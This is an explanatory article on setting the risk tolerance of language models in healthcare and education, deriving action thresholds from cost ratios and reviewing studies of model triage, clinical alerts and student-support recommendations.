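# Setting the risk tolerance of language models in healthcare and education

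## Probabilities, costs and risk attitudes

People ask language models whether a patient with chest pain should go to an emergency department, whether a struggling student needs a call from a tutor, and what mark an exam answer deserves, and they may act on the answers. The right answer is usually uncertain, so a model may act when action is not needed (a false positive) or fail to act when it is (a false negative). Reducing one kind of error generally increases the other. A model's risk tolerance, or risk attitude, is how readily it acts, waits or hands the case to a person at a given probability of harm. Setting it deliberately requires a little decision theory, most of which doctors and statisticians worked out decades before language models existed.

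Any decision under uncertainty depends on a probability and a value judgement. For a patient who may need emergency care, the probability is how likely an emergency is, and the value judgement is how bad it would be to miss one compared with sending someone to hospital unnecessarily. Facts about the patient bear on the probability but cannot settle the value judgement, which depends on things like how crowded the hospital is and whose interests count. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a study of emergency triage (sorting patients by urgency), points out that two clinicians can agree on the probability of an emergency and still recommend different things because they weigh the two mistakes differently. The distinction also affects how to correct a model, since one that cannot recognise an emergency needs better medical knowledge, while one that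 recognises it well enough but recommends hospital only when an emergency is nearly certain needs a different trade-off between the two mistakes.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that a patient needs emergency care. An unnecessary referral has cost cFP and a missed emergency has cost cFN. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the model refers the patient, the only possible mistake is a false positive, which happens with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost (the average over many such patients) is (1 − p) × cFP. If the model does not refer the patient, the only possible mistake is a false negative, which happens with probability p, so the expected cost is p × cFN.

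At some probability p* the two expected costs are equal:

p* × cFN = (1 − p*) × cFP

p* × (cFP + cFN) = cFP

p* = cFP / (cFP + cFN)

Acting has a lower expected cost than waiting only when the probability is above the action threshold, p*. Doubling both the cost of a false negative (cFN) and the cost of a false positive (cFP) leaves p* unchanged, so the value judgement can be expressed entirely by their ratio, cFN / cFP. If that ratio is R to 1, the threshold is 1 / (1 + R).

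| Cost ratio (false negative : false positive) | Action threshold |
|---|---|
| 1:10 | 90.9% |
| 1:1 | 50% |
| 5:1 | 16.7% |
| 10:1 | 9.1% |
| 100:1 | 1.0% |

Among a hundred patients who each have a 20% chance of an emergency, about twenty will have one. If a missed emergency counts as five units of cost and an unnecessary referral as one, referring everyone costs 80 units and referring no one costs 100, so referral is the better policy. At a 1:1 ratio, referring no one costs only 20 units and is the better policy. The formula gives the same answers faster, since 20% is above the 5:1 threshold of 16.7% and below the 1:1 threshold of 50%. Errors in a probability are most likely to change the advice near the threshold. At 5:1, if the true chance were 15%, referring everyone would cost 85 units and referring no one 75, so referral would no longer be the better policy.

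The same arithmetic applies to a student with a 20% chance of dropping out. A false positive takes an hour of a tutor's time and perhaps embarrasses a student who was doing fine, while a false negative means a student drops out without anyone having called. A college should make the call if it considers the false negative five times worse than the false positive, but not if it considers them equally bad.

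Even a correct decision can have a cost, since a patient whose disease is detected may still die of it. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) assigns a cost to each of the four outcomes of a medical decision: 95 for a disease that goes undetected, 15 for one that doctors detect and treat, 5 for an unneeded intervention and 0 for leaving a healthy person alone. The threshold then depends on how much more each mistake costs than the right decision in the same case. Missing the disease costs 80 more than treating it, and intervening on a healthy person costs 5 more than leaving them alone, so the ratio is 16:1 and the threshold is 5/85, or 5.9%. Putting the raw 95 and 5 into the short formula would instead give a ratio of 19:1 and a threshold of 5%. The gap is small here, but it widens when treatment does little good, because missing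 a case then adds little to the cost.

### The threshold approach in medicine

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer helped to bring this reasoning into clinical practice with a 1975 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, "Therapeutic decision making: A cost-benefit analysis". In it, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. A commentary by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, lists the article's assumptions, including that only one illness is in question and that a well-defined, effective treatment exists for it. Pauker and Kassirer called the gain from treating a sick patient the benefit, B, and the loss from treating a healthy one the harm, H (the commentary calls it "cost"). *The threshold model revisited*, by Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), gives the resulting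 threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H). Since B is also what is lost when a sick patient goes untreated, it corresponds to cFN, and H corresponds to cFP, so the formula is the same as the one derived above.

Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, gives the example of a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. Untreated, a patient with a clot has a 10% chance of dying in the short term, and anticoagulant drugs cut that to 2%. In a patient with no clot, the same drugs carry a 1% chance of fatal bleeding. The benefit is 8 percentage points and the harm is 1, so treatment is the better choice when the probability of a clot is above 1/9, or 11.1%. This threshold follows directly from the 8:1 ratio, though it can feel wrong to give a risky drug to people who are nearly 90% likely not to need it. The ratio does not have to be exact. If the true ratio is between 15:1 and 5:1, the threshold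 is between about 6% and 17%, and for a patient well outside that range the decision is the same whichever ratio is right.

Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds the option of ordering a test before deciding, which creates two thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor neither tests nor treats, above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor treats without testing, and between them the doctor tests and acts on the result. Habbema also calculates these thresholds for the clot, using an imaging test that settles the diagnosis but kills 0.2% of the patients who undergo it. Testing is best when the probability of a clot is between 2.5% and 80%. A safe and accurate source of further information therefore replaces the single cut-off with a wide middle band. Deferral, in which a model passes the case to a person, creates a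 similar band and has its own disadvantages.

According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, clinicians have made little use of the threshold model because its thresholds looked implausibly far from the ones at which they actually treat. They attribute this partly to misapplication. When the outcome that treatment should prevent also defines the disease, as with a recurring clot, the calculation counts that outcome twice. Gouvernet and colleagues add that people grasp probabilities poorly and struggle to put numbers on how good or bad an outcome is.

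Some evidence suggests that doctors still follow a threshold. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians, written cases about a clot in the lung and about leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat as the benefit shrank relative to the harm, as the threshold model predicts. The test favoured the model, since the instructions before the first case included the calculated threshold. Even so, a version of the model that accounted for intuition and regret matched the physicians' choices better than the plain calculation.

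*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the same rule for machine learning programs that sort examples into classes when some errors cost more than others. The program should predict the class with the lowest expected cost. Elkan advises training the program on the data as they are and then using its probabilities to calculate expected costs, instead of rebalancing the training examples to push it towards one answer. The same probabilities can then still be used if someone changes their mind about the costs.

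### Discrimination and the ROC curve

How useful a threshold is depends on the quality of the probabilities it is applied to. One measure of quality is discrimination, which is how well a model ranks higher-risk cases above lower-risk ones. Suppose a model gives ten patients probabilities of 90, 70, 60, 40, 30, 20, 15, 10, 5 and 2 per cent of having an emergency, and the four true emergencies are the patients at 90, 70, 40 and 20. The ranking is good but imperfect. For example, the patient at 60 was fine but ranks above the emergencies at 40 and 20. Different cost ratios set different thresholds, so they give different results from the same ten probabilities.

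| Cost ratio | Threshold | Emergencies caught | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 5:1 | 16.7% | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| 10:1 | 9.1% | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these results for every possible threshold. The vertical axis shows the share of emergencies caught (the sensitivity), and the horizontal axis shows the share of non-emergencies referred by mistake (the false positive rate). A threshold so high that nobody goes to hospital is at the bottom left corner, and one so low that everybody goes is at the top right. Lowering the threshold moves the point up, to the right, or both. Similarly, McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) wrote that when a medical test gives a reading on a scale, a physician can move the cut-off to suit the goal, and that the choice depends on whether the concern is health, money or information.

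The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the example, the model orders 21 of the 24 such pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.875. The AUROC describes the whole curve and doesn't show which point on it a model uses. For example, Yamin and colleagues found in July 2026 that GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, all at high reasoning settings, ranked the main set of written triage cases with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99. With no priorities stated, the last three still differed in how often they raised a false alarm, from 12% to 28% of non-emergencies.

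### Two meanings of "calibrated"

A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong probabilities. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the event happens, so that about one in five patients given a 20% chance of an emergency has one. Halving every probability in the ten-patient example leaves the order and the AUROC of 0.875 unchanged, but the patient at 20% drops to 10%, below the 5:1 threshold of 16.7%, and the model misses that emergency. Applying this threshold to the halved probabilities is the same as applying a 33.3% threshold to the original ones, which is the threshold for a ratio of 2:1. The system would look as if it had been set to tolerate more missed emergencies, when the fault was in its probability estimates.

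Most of the 18 language model configurations that Yamin and colleagues tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities, even though they ranked cases extremely well. A hospital can work around this by choosing the threshold from a sample of its own reviewed cases, but the probabilities remain wrong and should not be quoted to patients uncorrected. Conventional prediction models need the same caution. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of a model that predicts deaths in neurological intensive care, reports acceptable calibration with mild overprediction at the top of the range. At the cut-off used in the external validation, nearly 70% of the patients whom the model classed as high risk survived to leave hospital. A false positive there could lead doctors to give up on a patient too early, which is much worse than an unnecessary trip to an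 emergency department.

People also call an attitude to risk "well-calibrated" when its cost ratio suits the setting. "Fitted" is less likely to be confused with the calibration of probabilities. A crowded city hospital and a remote clinic could share a model with perfectly calibrated probabilities and reasonably want different thresholds. Counting outcomes can test the probabilities, but it couldn't show that either threshold was wrong, because the right threshold also depends on how much a missed emergency matters, which those counts don't measure.

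### Three things called a risk attitude

The phrase "risk attitude" is also ambiguous. Often it means how someone weighs two errors against each other, which has been the subject so far. Pearson, Goldman and Orav (1995), in *Triage decisions for emergency department patients with chest pain*, measured physicians' willingness to take risks with six questions and compared the answers with their decisions over a year at a teaching hospital. The risk seekers admitted 31% of their chest-pain patients, the middle group 44% and the risk avoiders 53%, and the differences persisted after adjustment for clinical factors. A difference in cost ratios is a natural explanation, but admission rates alone cannot prove it, since cautious physicians may also have believed that heart attacks were more likely. The study also cannot show who was right, because the risk seekers sent 92 patients home and the risk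 avoiders 66, too few to reveal a modest difference in deaths.

Economists use "risk aversion" in a narrower sense, to mean preferring a certain sum to a gamble that is worth as much or more on average. Suppose someone can choose between $1,000 in cash and a 5% chance of $100,000. The gamble is worth $5,000 on average, and a person who cares only about averages takes it. But most people get less from each further dollar than from the one before. Economists represent this with a concave utility function, which flattens as the sum grows. If the function is the square root, the cash has a utility of about 31.6 and the gamble 0.05 × 316, or about 15.8, so this person takes the cash. The two offers come from a questionnaire on financial risk that Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, put to six small open models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. All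 six scored as average when the prompt was neutral. The researchers also fitted utility functions to the models' choices between lotteries. The best fit predicted 94% of the choices of one Llama model but only 60% of those of a small DeepSeek reasoning model, where random guessing would get about half, so calling the DeepSeek model risk-averse or risk-seeking would not mean much.

Risk aversion is distinct from how someone weighs false negatives against false positives, but it affects that weighing. Felder and Mayrhofer (2014) explain in *Risk Preferences* that effective treatment works like insurance, because it removes the worst outcome, being sick and untreated. A risk-averse person will therefore treat at a lower probability of illness. In *Patient Preferences and Treatment Thresholds under Diagnostic Risk*, a laboratory experiment, the average threshold was 29.3%, compared with 50% for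 a risk-neutral person. Risk aversion accounted for three quarters of the difference, and the rest came from prudence, roughly a reluctance to face extra risk when things are already bad. However, a risk-neutral person who considers a false negative 2.4 times as bad as a false positive would also have a threshold of 29.3%, so an observer can't tell the two people apart from the threshold alone. This may not matter much to someone setting up a triage system, as long as nobody uses a model's answers about lotteries to predict how it will treat a possible stroke.

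The remaining sense is how readily a model defers to a person. One model might count a missed emergency as ten times worse than a false alarm but decide every case itself, while another might weigh the two errors equally but refer half its cases to a nurse. Both could be called cautious, and an instruction to "be more careful" could lead a model either to give missed emergencies more weight or to refer more cases.

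### Why silence about costs still leaves a trade-off

Most people who ask a model for medical advice don't say how bad they consider a missed emergency relative to a false alarm, but the model must still decide whether to recommend hospital. If, over many cases, it sends patients only when their chance of an emergency is above 10%, it is behaving as though a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm. Every threshold implies some such weighting, including 50%, which treats a missed heart attack and a wasted journey as equally bad. An answer that doesn't mention hospital counts as not sending the patient, so it is a false negative if the patient needed to go.

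This implied cost ratio is the model's default trade-off. Yamin and colleagues estimated it by comparing each model's decisions with the probabilities it gave when asked only for probabilities. The defaults ranged from moderate to strong weighting of missed emergencies, and differed between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. The researchers see little reason to expect such defaults to match what clinicians, patients or hospitals would choose. A single ratio also only summarizes a model's decisions. A model may send one patient to hospital at a 15% probability of an emergency and keep another at home at 40% because the two descriptions were worded differently. No single threshold describes such a model, because the weight it gives a missed emergency changes from patient to patient.

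## Clinical decisions that language models now inform

Patients ask language models whether a symptom needs a doctor, and clinicians use them to choose tests and treatments and to check their own plans. OpenAI offers verified medical professionals in the United States a free version of ChatGPT for clinicians, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026). Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has run a model in the background of ordinary consultations. Researchers have also tried models on emergency triage, using past patients' records. The relative weighting of errors that suits one of these decisions can be badly wrong for another.

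A patient with chest pain and a patient with a sore throat may each have a 10% chance of the condition in question, a heart attack for the first and a bacterial infection for the second. If missing a heart attack is 50 times as bad as an unneeded trip to hospital, the threshold for acting is about 2% and the first patient should go. A throat infection usually clears up without treatment, while an unneeded antibiotic can cause side effects and helps resistant bacteria spread. If missing the infection and prescribing an unneeded antibiotic are about equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the second patient should not get the drug. These ratios are illustrative, but any single threshold would treat both patients the same way and be wrong for one of them.

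The mistakes also fall on different people.

| Decision | Who uses the model | What is uncertain | Cost of a false negative | Cost of a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to seek care | Patients and carers | Whether the symptoms are urgent | The patient gets treatment too late | The patient has a needless trip and worry, and services have less time for others |
| Emergency triage | Triage nurses and doctors | How long the patient can safely wait | The patient gets worse in the waiting room | Sicker patients wait longer |
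| Tests and monitoring | Clinicians | Whether disease is present or developing | A treatable problem goes unnoticed | The patient has needless procedures, and others wait for the scanner or bed |
| Starting or changing treatment | Clinicians and patients | Whether the patient will benefit | The patient goes without effective treatment | The patient has side effects, and with antibiotics other people face more resistance |
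| Warning of an error | Clinicians | Whether the plan contains a mistake | The patient gets the wrong care | The clinician loses time and may start to ignore warnings |

### Advice to patients

A patient at home can give a model only the symptoms they notice and think to mention, and no clinician checks the answer before the patient acts on it. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 in July 2026. A third of the questions called for immediate emergency care, a third for an assessment within three days, and a third for a routine appointment or care at home. A panel of clinicians set the correct level of urgency for each question beforehand, and two respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing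 which model wrote them.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage, all 150 questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Over-triage, all 150 questions | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Under-triage, 50 high-risk questions | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| High-risk answers without an acceptable recommendation | 16% | 28% | 38% |

ChatGPT-5.5 had the least under-triage and the least over-triage. If it had only been more cautious than the other models, it would have had the most over-triage. The differences in over-triage are small enough to be chance, but nothing suggests that ChatGPT-5.5 missed fewer urgent cases by raising more false alarms. It was better at judging how urgent each case was. Instructing Grok 4.1 to be more careful would therefore probably not make it perform as well, since it would miss fewer urgent cases only by over-referring more.

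The high-risk under-triage rates may be slightly too low. No advice can be too urgent for someone who needs an ambulance, so an unacceptable answer to a high-risk question must either recommend care that isn't urgent enough or recommend nothing. Eight of ChatGPT-5.5's 50 high-risk answers were unacceptable, but the researchers counted only four as under-triage, and the model gave no recommendation only twice in the whole test. At least two answers are therefore unexplained, and the other models' figures have similar gaps. The bottom row of the table is safer to plan with because, for someone who is struggling to breathe, an answer that never mentions hospital is little better than one that advises waiting.

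Xiao and colleagues chose equal numbers of high-, moderate- and low-risk questions, but real patients' questions will not divide so evenly. Over-triage was possible only in the 100 questions below the highest urgency, so ChatGPT-5.5's eight cases amount to 8% of those. If 20 in every 1,000 real questions described an emergency, the model would, at the same rates, miss about three of them and give overly urgent advice on nearly 80 of the other 980. Even if each miss counted ten times as much as each false alarm, the false alarms would together outweigh the misses, although many might only mean seeing a doctor sooner than necessary.

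The researchers also repeated every question word for word about ten days later. ChatGPT-5.5 changed its recommended urgency by at least two of the five levels, or switched between emergency care and routine or home care, on two questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so on five and Grok 4.1 on eight. Because the researchers used the public websites, they could not tell whether a company had changed its model between the two rounds. None of the three is a dedicated health product. ChatGPT Health is, and a triage study of it has led to a separate dispute about missed emergencies.

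### Emergency department triage

Over-triage in an emergency department can harm sicker patients, because moving one patient up the queue makes others wait longer. Trauma services have nevertheless explicitly chosen to risk over-triage rather than under-triage. They aim to keep under-triage to 5% or less and accept over-triage of up to 35%, according to *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025). A review cited in that paper put under-triage in the field at 14% to 34%, well above the target, and over-triage at 12% to 31%, within the accepted limit.

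In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the records of 39,375 emergency patients seen at a university hospital in Thessaloniki between June 2024 and July 2025. The models were GPT-5 in its Thinking and Instant modes, Gemini 2.5, Qwen 3, Grok 4.0, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each assigned patients a level on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level triage scale, and predicted whether they needed admission. The researchers compared the answers with those of the 25 doctors who had triaged the patients in person. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, DeepSeek scored 0.467 and GPT-5 Instant 0.176. Each model, on average, rated patients as more urgent than the doctors had.

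This is evidence of over-triage only if the doctors were right, and the researchers did not follow up with the patients to find out. It also doesn't show that the models put more weight on missed emergencies than the doctors did, because the doctors could see their patients, while the models had only the age, symptoms and any recorded measurements. Having less information can by itself lead to more over-triage. Suppose 15% of patients are emergencies and the threshold for treating a patient as one is 9.1%, which corresponds to a ratio of 10:1. Someone who knows nothing else about the patients should treat all of them as emergencies, but someone with the same ratio who can see that most of them look well can let those wait.

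The models differed more in predicting admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly identified about 75% of the patients whom doctors admitted and about 76% of those they did not. Qwen 3 correctly identified 79% of the admitted patients but only 57% of the others. If a quarter of patients need admission, Qwen 3 would catch one more of them per 100 patients than Claude Sonnet 4, but would also recommend about 14 more unnecessary admissions. That is worthwhile only if a missed admission is more than 14 times as bad as an unnecessary one. A hospital with empty beds might accept this trade-off, but a full one probably would not.

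GPT-5 Instant had the opposite problem. It caught fewer than 25% of the patients who needed admission, while recommending admission for about 15% of those who did not. These rates are so close that the model barely distinguished the two groups, and a different threshold would not have helped much. It also overestimated urgency, on average, on the triage scale. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model that overestimates urgency will also be cautious about sending patients home.

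### Tests and monitoring

Doctors sometimes have to decide on tests for a complication that has not happened yet. After an aneurysm bursts and bleeds around the brain, some patients develop delayed cerebral ischemia, a loss of blood supply to part of the brain, typically three to 14 days later. Doctors can watch high-risk patients more closely and order more scans, but intensive care beds and scanners are limited.

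*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 Thinking with two experienced intensive care specialists in May 2026. The study used the records of 216 patients at a hospital in Antalya. Of these patients, 60 had developed delayed cerebral ischemia, 141 had not, and 15 cases were unclear. The model and the specialists predicted each patient's risk three times, first using data from the first day, then adding data from the third day, and then from the fifth.

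The researchers used "false reassurance" to mean rating a patient low-risk who later developed the complication. The model made this error for 11.7% of the 60 patients at the first assessment, 5.0% at the second and 3.3% at the third, while the specialists' rates were between 11.7% and 23.3%. The model missed fewer cases because it rated fewer people low-risk. Among patients who never developed the complication, it gave that rating in 30.5% of assessments, compared with about 53% for the specialists. It ranked patients by risk no better than the specialists did, with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.75, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 for them. The specialists could have reached a similar miss rate by rating fewer patients low-risk.

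At an average assessment, the model wrongly labelled about six fewer patients as low-risk than a specialist did, but it also withheld that label from about 32 more patients who turned out to be fine. This extra caution is worthwhile if missing a case is more than about five times as bad as monitoring someone unnecessarily, which seems plausible for a complication that can cause permanent brain damage. It might not be worthwhile in a unit that had to turn other patients away to do the monitoring.

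The improvement between the first and third assessments is less impressive than it looks, because the model was partly detecting a complication that had already begun. By the fifth day, 16 of the 60 patients already showed signs of it. The model's confidence scores were also a poor guide to which predictions to trust, since about a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong.

### Starting or changing treatment

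The treatment threshold differs between drugs, and between patients taking the same drug, because the benefits and harms vary. Slightly raised blood pressure does damage over years, so waiting three months to see whether diet and exercise lower it adds little risk, whereas starting a drug can mean taking it for decades. Very high blood pressure in pregnancy can cause a stroke within hours, so delay is much more dangerous.

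*Adherence of Free-Tier Large Language Models* (Polus, Boczkowski and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in January 2026 with 40 questions about the European Society of Cardiology's blood pressure guidelines. One physician judged 80% to 82.5% of each model's answers correct. In the wrong answers, the researchers noticed a "safety bias" towards intensive treatment. The models tended to recommend immediate drug treatment for high-risk patients with slightly raised blood pressure, although the guidelines recommend three months of lifestyle changes first. All three also recommended urgent hospital admission for a pregnant woman with a reading of 166/121, whereas the guidelines recommend only that doctors consider it.

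The published examples support this only in part. One question asked for a yes or no on whether the guidelines recommend drugs for a man who had had a heart attack, which left little room for "yes, but in three months". For a woman with diabetes, GPT-5.2 did put lifestyle changes before drugs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended starting both together. For the pregnant woman, urgent admission may be the better choice even if it goes further than the guidelines, because a needless night in hospital is far less harmful than a stroke.

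Polus and colleagues link their finding to two studies from 2023. In one, models recommended emergency care for problems that a family doctor could handle, and in the other they recommended unnecessary tests. Those models are long out of date, and more recent evidence does not show a general bias towards caution. The models in Thessaloniki over-triaged and GPT-5.5 Thinking was cautious about brain complications, but GPT-5 Instant missed most admissions and Grok 4.1 under-triaged more often than it over-triaged. Anyone setting up a model for treatment advice would have to check which way it errs on the treatments in question.

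### Warning a clinician of a possible error

A model can also check what a clinician has written and alert them only when it finds a problem. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Njeri, a clinician at Penda Health, described how the tool used there, AI Consult, helped her notice a problem in a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. If such a tool misses a problem, the patient gets the same care they would have had without it, unless the clinician has come to rely on the tool and checks less carefully.

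A false alarm takes only a moment to read, but a clinician who sees too many starts to ignore warnings, including correct ones. Lowering the threshold for a warning can therefore let more errors through, an effect that the simple formula for the action threshold leaves out.

Penda graded the warnings that its clinicians received from a language model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4o reviewed the medical record each time a clinician finished an important part of it, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick meant no concerns. A yellow bell meant a moderate concern, which the clinician could open or leave. A red alert appeared on top of the record, and the clinician had to acknowledge it before going on but could still keep their plan. A false yellow warning disrupts the clinician much less than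 a false red one, so yellow warnings can have a lower threshold.

Penda's staff set the tool's alert thresholds without having to choose a numerical cost ratio. They described each colour in the model's instructions, gave examples, and adjusted both after watching clinicians use the tool. They made missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, a reason for a red alert, because a clinician can hardly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinics' way of working too much, so Penda made that threshold more lenient. It also stopped the tool from asking for tests that the clinics could not do.

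In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 without knowing who had used the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The share of their visits that initially drew a red alert fell from 45% at the start of the study to 35% by the end. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered the alerts. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as those who never saw them. They resolved more after Penda introduced coaching and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

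A language model may affect clinicians' notes more than it affects patients, because a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make the same care look better to a reviewer. Researchers can address this by having someone else see the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) did this at two clinics in Nigeria in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* Physicians on site examined and treated the same patients as the health workers. They also assessed the health workers' care plans from before and after a model's feedback, without knowing which was which. The researchers also used laboratory tests for common conditions.

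A later randomized trial at Penda measured patient outcomes (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and the tool again used GPT-4o. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency care and a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so the result makes a large benefit unlikely but leaves a modest one possible.

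In the trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, ignored it in 23.2%, and followed part of it in the rest. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases. False alarms among the red alerts were evidently not the main problem, and making the tool more sensitive would do little for patients whose clinicians already disregard good advice. The panel reviewed only red alerts, so we can't tell from its ratings how many errors the tool failed to flag. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that the risk in a clinician's first notes was fully removed in only 8.0% of encounters.

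The tool did not clearly reduce antibiotic use. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics when the clinician had the tool and 79% when the clinician did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 that the model cost to run. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have switched to cheaper antibiotics, which would save money without reducing resistance.

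## Educational decisions that language models now inform

Schools and universities can use language models to help decide which students to contact, what marks to give, whether a student wrote an essay without AI, and whom to admit. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff, 2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act treats most such uses as high-risk because they can affect a person's education, career and livelihood. In the table below, "acting" means contacting the student, taking off marks, accusing the student or offering a place.

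| Decision | False positive | False negative | Can the mistake be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacting a student | A tutor loses time, and a student who was coping may worry | A failing student gets no help | An unneeded call is soon over. A failed course costs months and fees to repeat |
| Marking | A student loses marks they deserved | A student keeps undeserved marks and may not learn of the error, and classmates rank lower | An appeal can restore lost marks. Few students report a mark that is too high |
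| Judging AI use | An honest student faces a misconduct charge | A student gets credit for work they did not do, which is unfair to classmates | A school can withdraw a charge, but not the stress it caused |
| Admissions | A student struggles on the course, and another applicant loses the place | A capable applicant goes elsewhere or gives up | Applicants can reapply, usually a year later |

A school that used a single threshold for all these decisions would serve some students badly. With a threshold of 50%, a student with a 40% chance of failing would get no call, while a student whose essay was 60% likely to be AI-written would face an accusation. Most schools would want the reverse. If missing a failing student is five times as bad as an unneeded call, the threshold for calling is 16.7%. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed case of cheating, the threshold for accusing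 is 90.9%. Telling a model to "be cautious" would not produce both thresholds, because caution means calling even when the risk of failure is low but accusing only when cheating is very likely.

The ratio also depends on what the school does with the prediction. A call offering help does little harm if the prediction is wrong, but a letter advising a struggling student to leave the course could do serious harm, so the letter needs a much higher threshold. Similarly, asking a student how they wrote an essay requires less certainty than charging them with misconduct.

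There is less evidence from real classrooms than from clinics. The randomized trials at Penda Health covered thousands of real visits. The education studies here use old student records, a single exam, collections of essays or invented applicants. One examines real admissions decisions, but people made them. None follows students who were treated differently because of a model's recommendation.

### Contacting a student who may be failing

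Kieser and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical system that predicts who will fail a physics exam. Of 1,000 students, 50 fail. The system warns about 80 students, 30 of whom go on to fail, and misses the other 20. It is right about 930 students, or 93%, which is lower than the 95% a system would get right by never warning anyone.

Kieser and colleagues regard the 20 missed students as the worst of the possible outcomes and call such a system unethical to use. They also compare its 60% detection rate to a coin toss, but a coin would wrongly flag about 475 of the 950 students who passed, while this system flags only 50. The problem may just be that its threshold is too high. Compared with warning nobody, the system finds 30 failing students and makes 50 unneeded calls, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 1.7 times as bad as an unneeded call. If a miss is five times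 as bad, the college should keep lowering the threshold as long as more than one in six of the extra calls reaches a student who would fail.

This assumes that a call helps. If failing the exam is 50 times as bad as an unneeded call, but a call prevents only one failure in ten, then missing a student who is going to fail is only about five times as bad as calling one unnecessarily. A college that doesn't know how often its calls work can't set this threshold well, however good its predictions are.

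A college can also match the response to the risk, as Penda did with its yellow and red warnings. *EduRiskX* (2026) describes an early-warning system that sorts students into four levels of risk, each with a recommended intensity of help. A college can set a lower probability of failure as the threshold for sending an automatic reminder than for offering an hour with a tutor.

In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, Atkinson (June 2026) tested how a language model decides what support to offer students. The study used the records of 800 Open University students on days 14, 28, 56 and 112 of their courses. Atkinson gave GPT-4o information such as each student's marks, activity on the course website and lateness in handing in work. The model then recommended a tutor call, extra material, a reminder, a lighter course load or no action. Atkinson compared its answers with those of a rule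 that could also use the student's final result. On day 56, the rule called for action for 29.9% of the students, while GPT-4o recommended it for 73.5%.

GPT-4o recommended action for 73.5% of students, but only 29.9% needed it. The paper reports this gap as a 43-percentage-point "false-positive intervention rate". The false positive rate usually means the share of students needing no action for whom the model recommended it, and that must have been at least 62%. Even if GPT-4o picked out every student who needed action, it also recommended action for another 43.6% of all students, out of the 70.1% who needed none.

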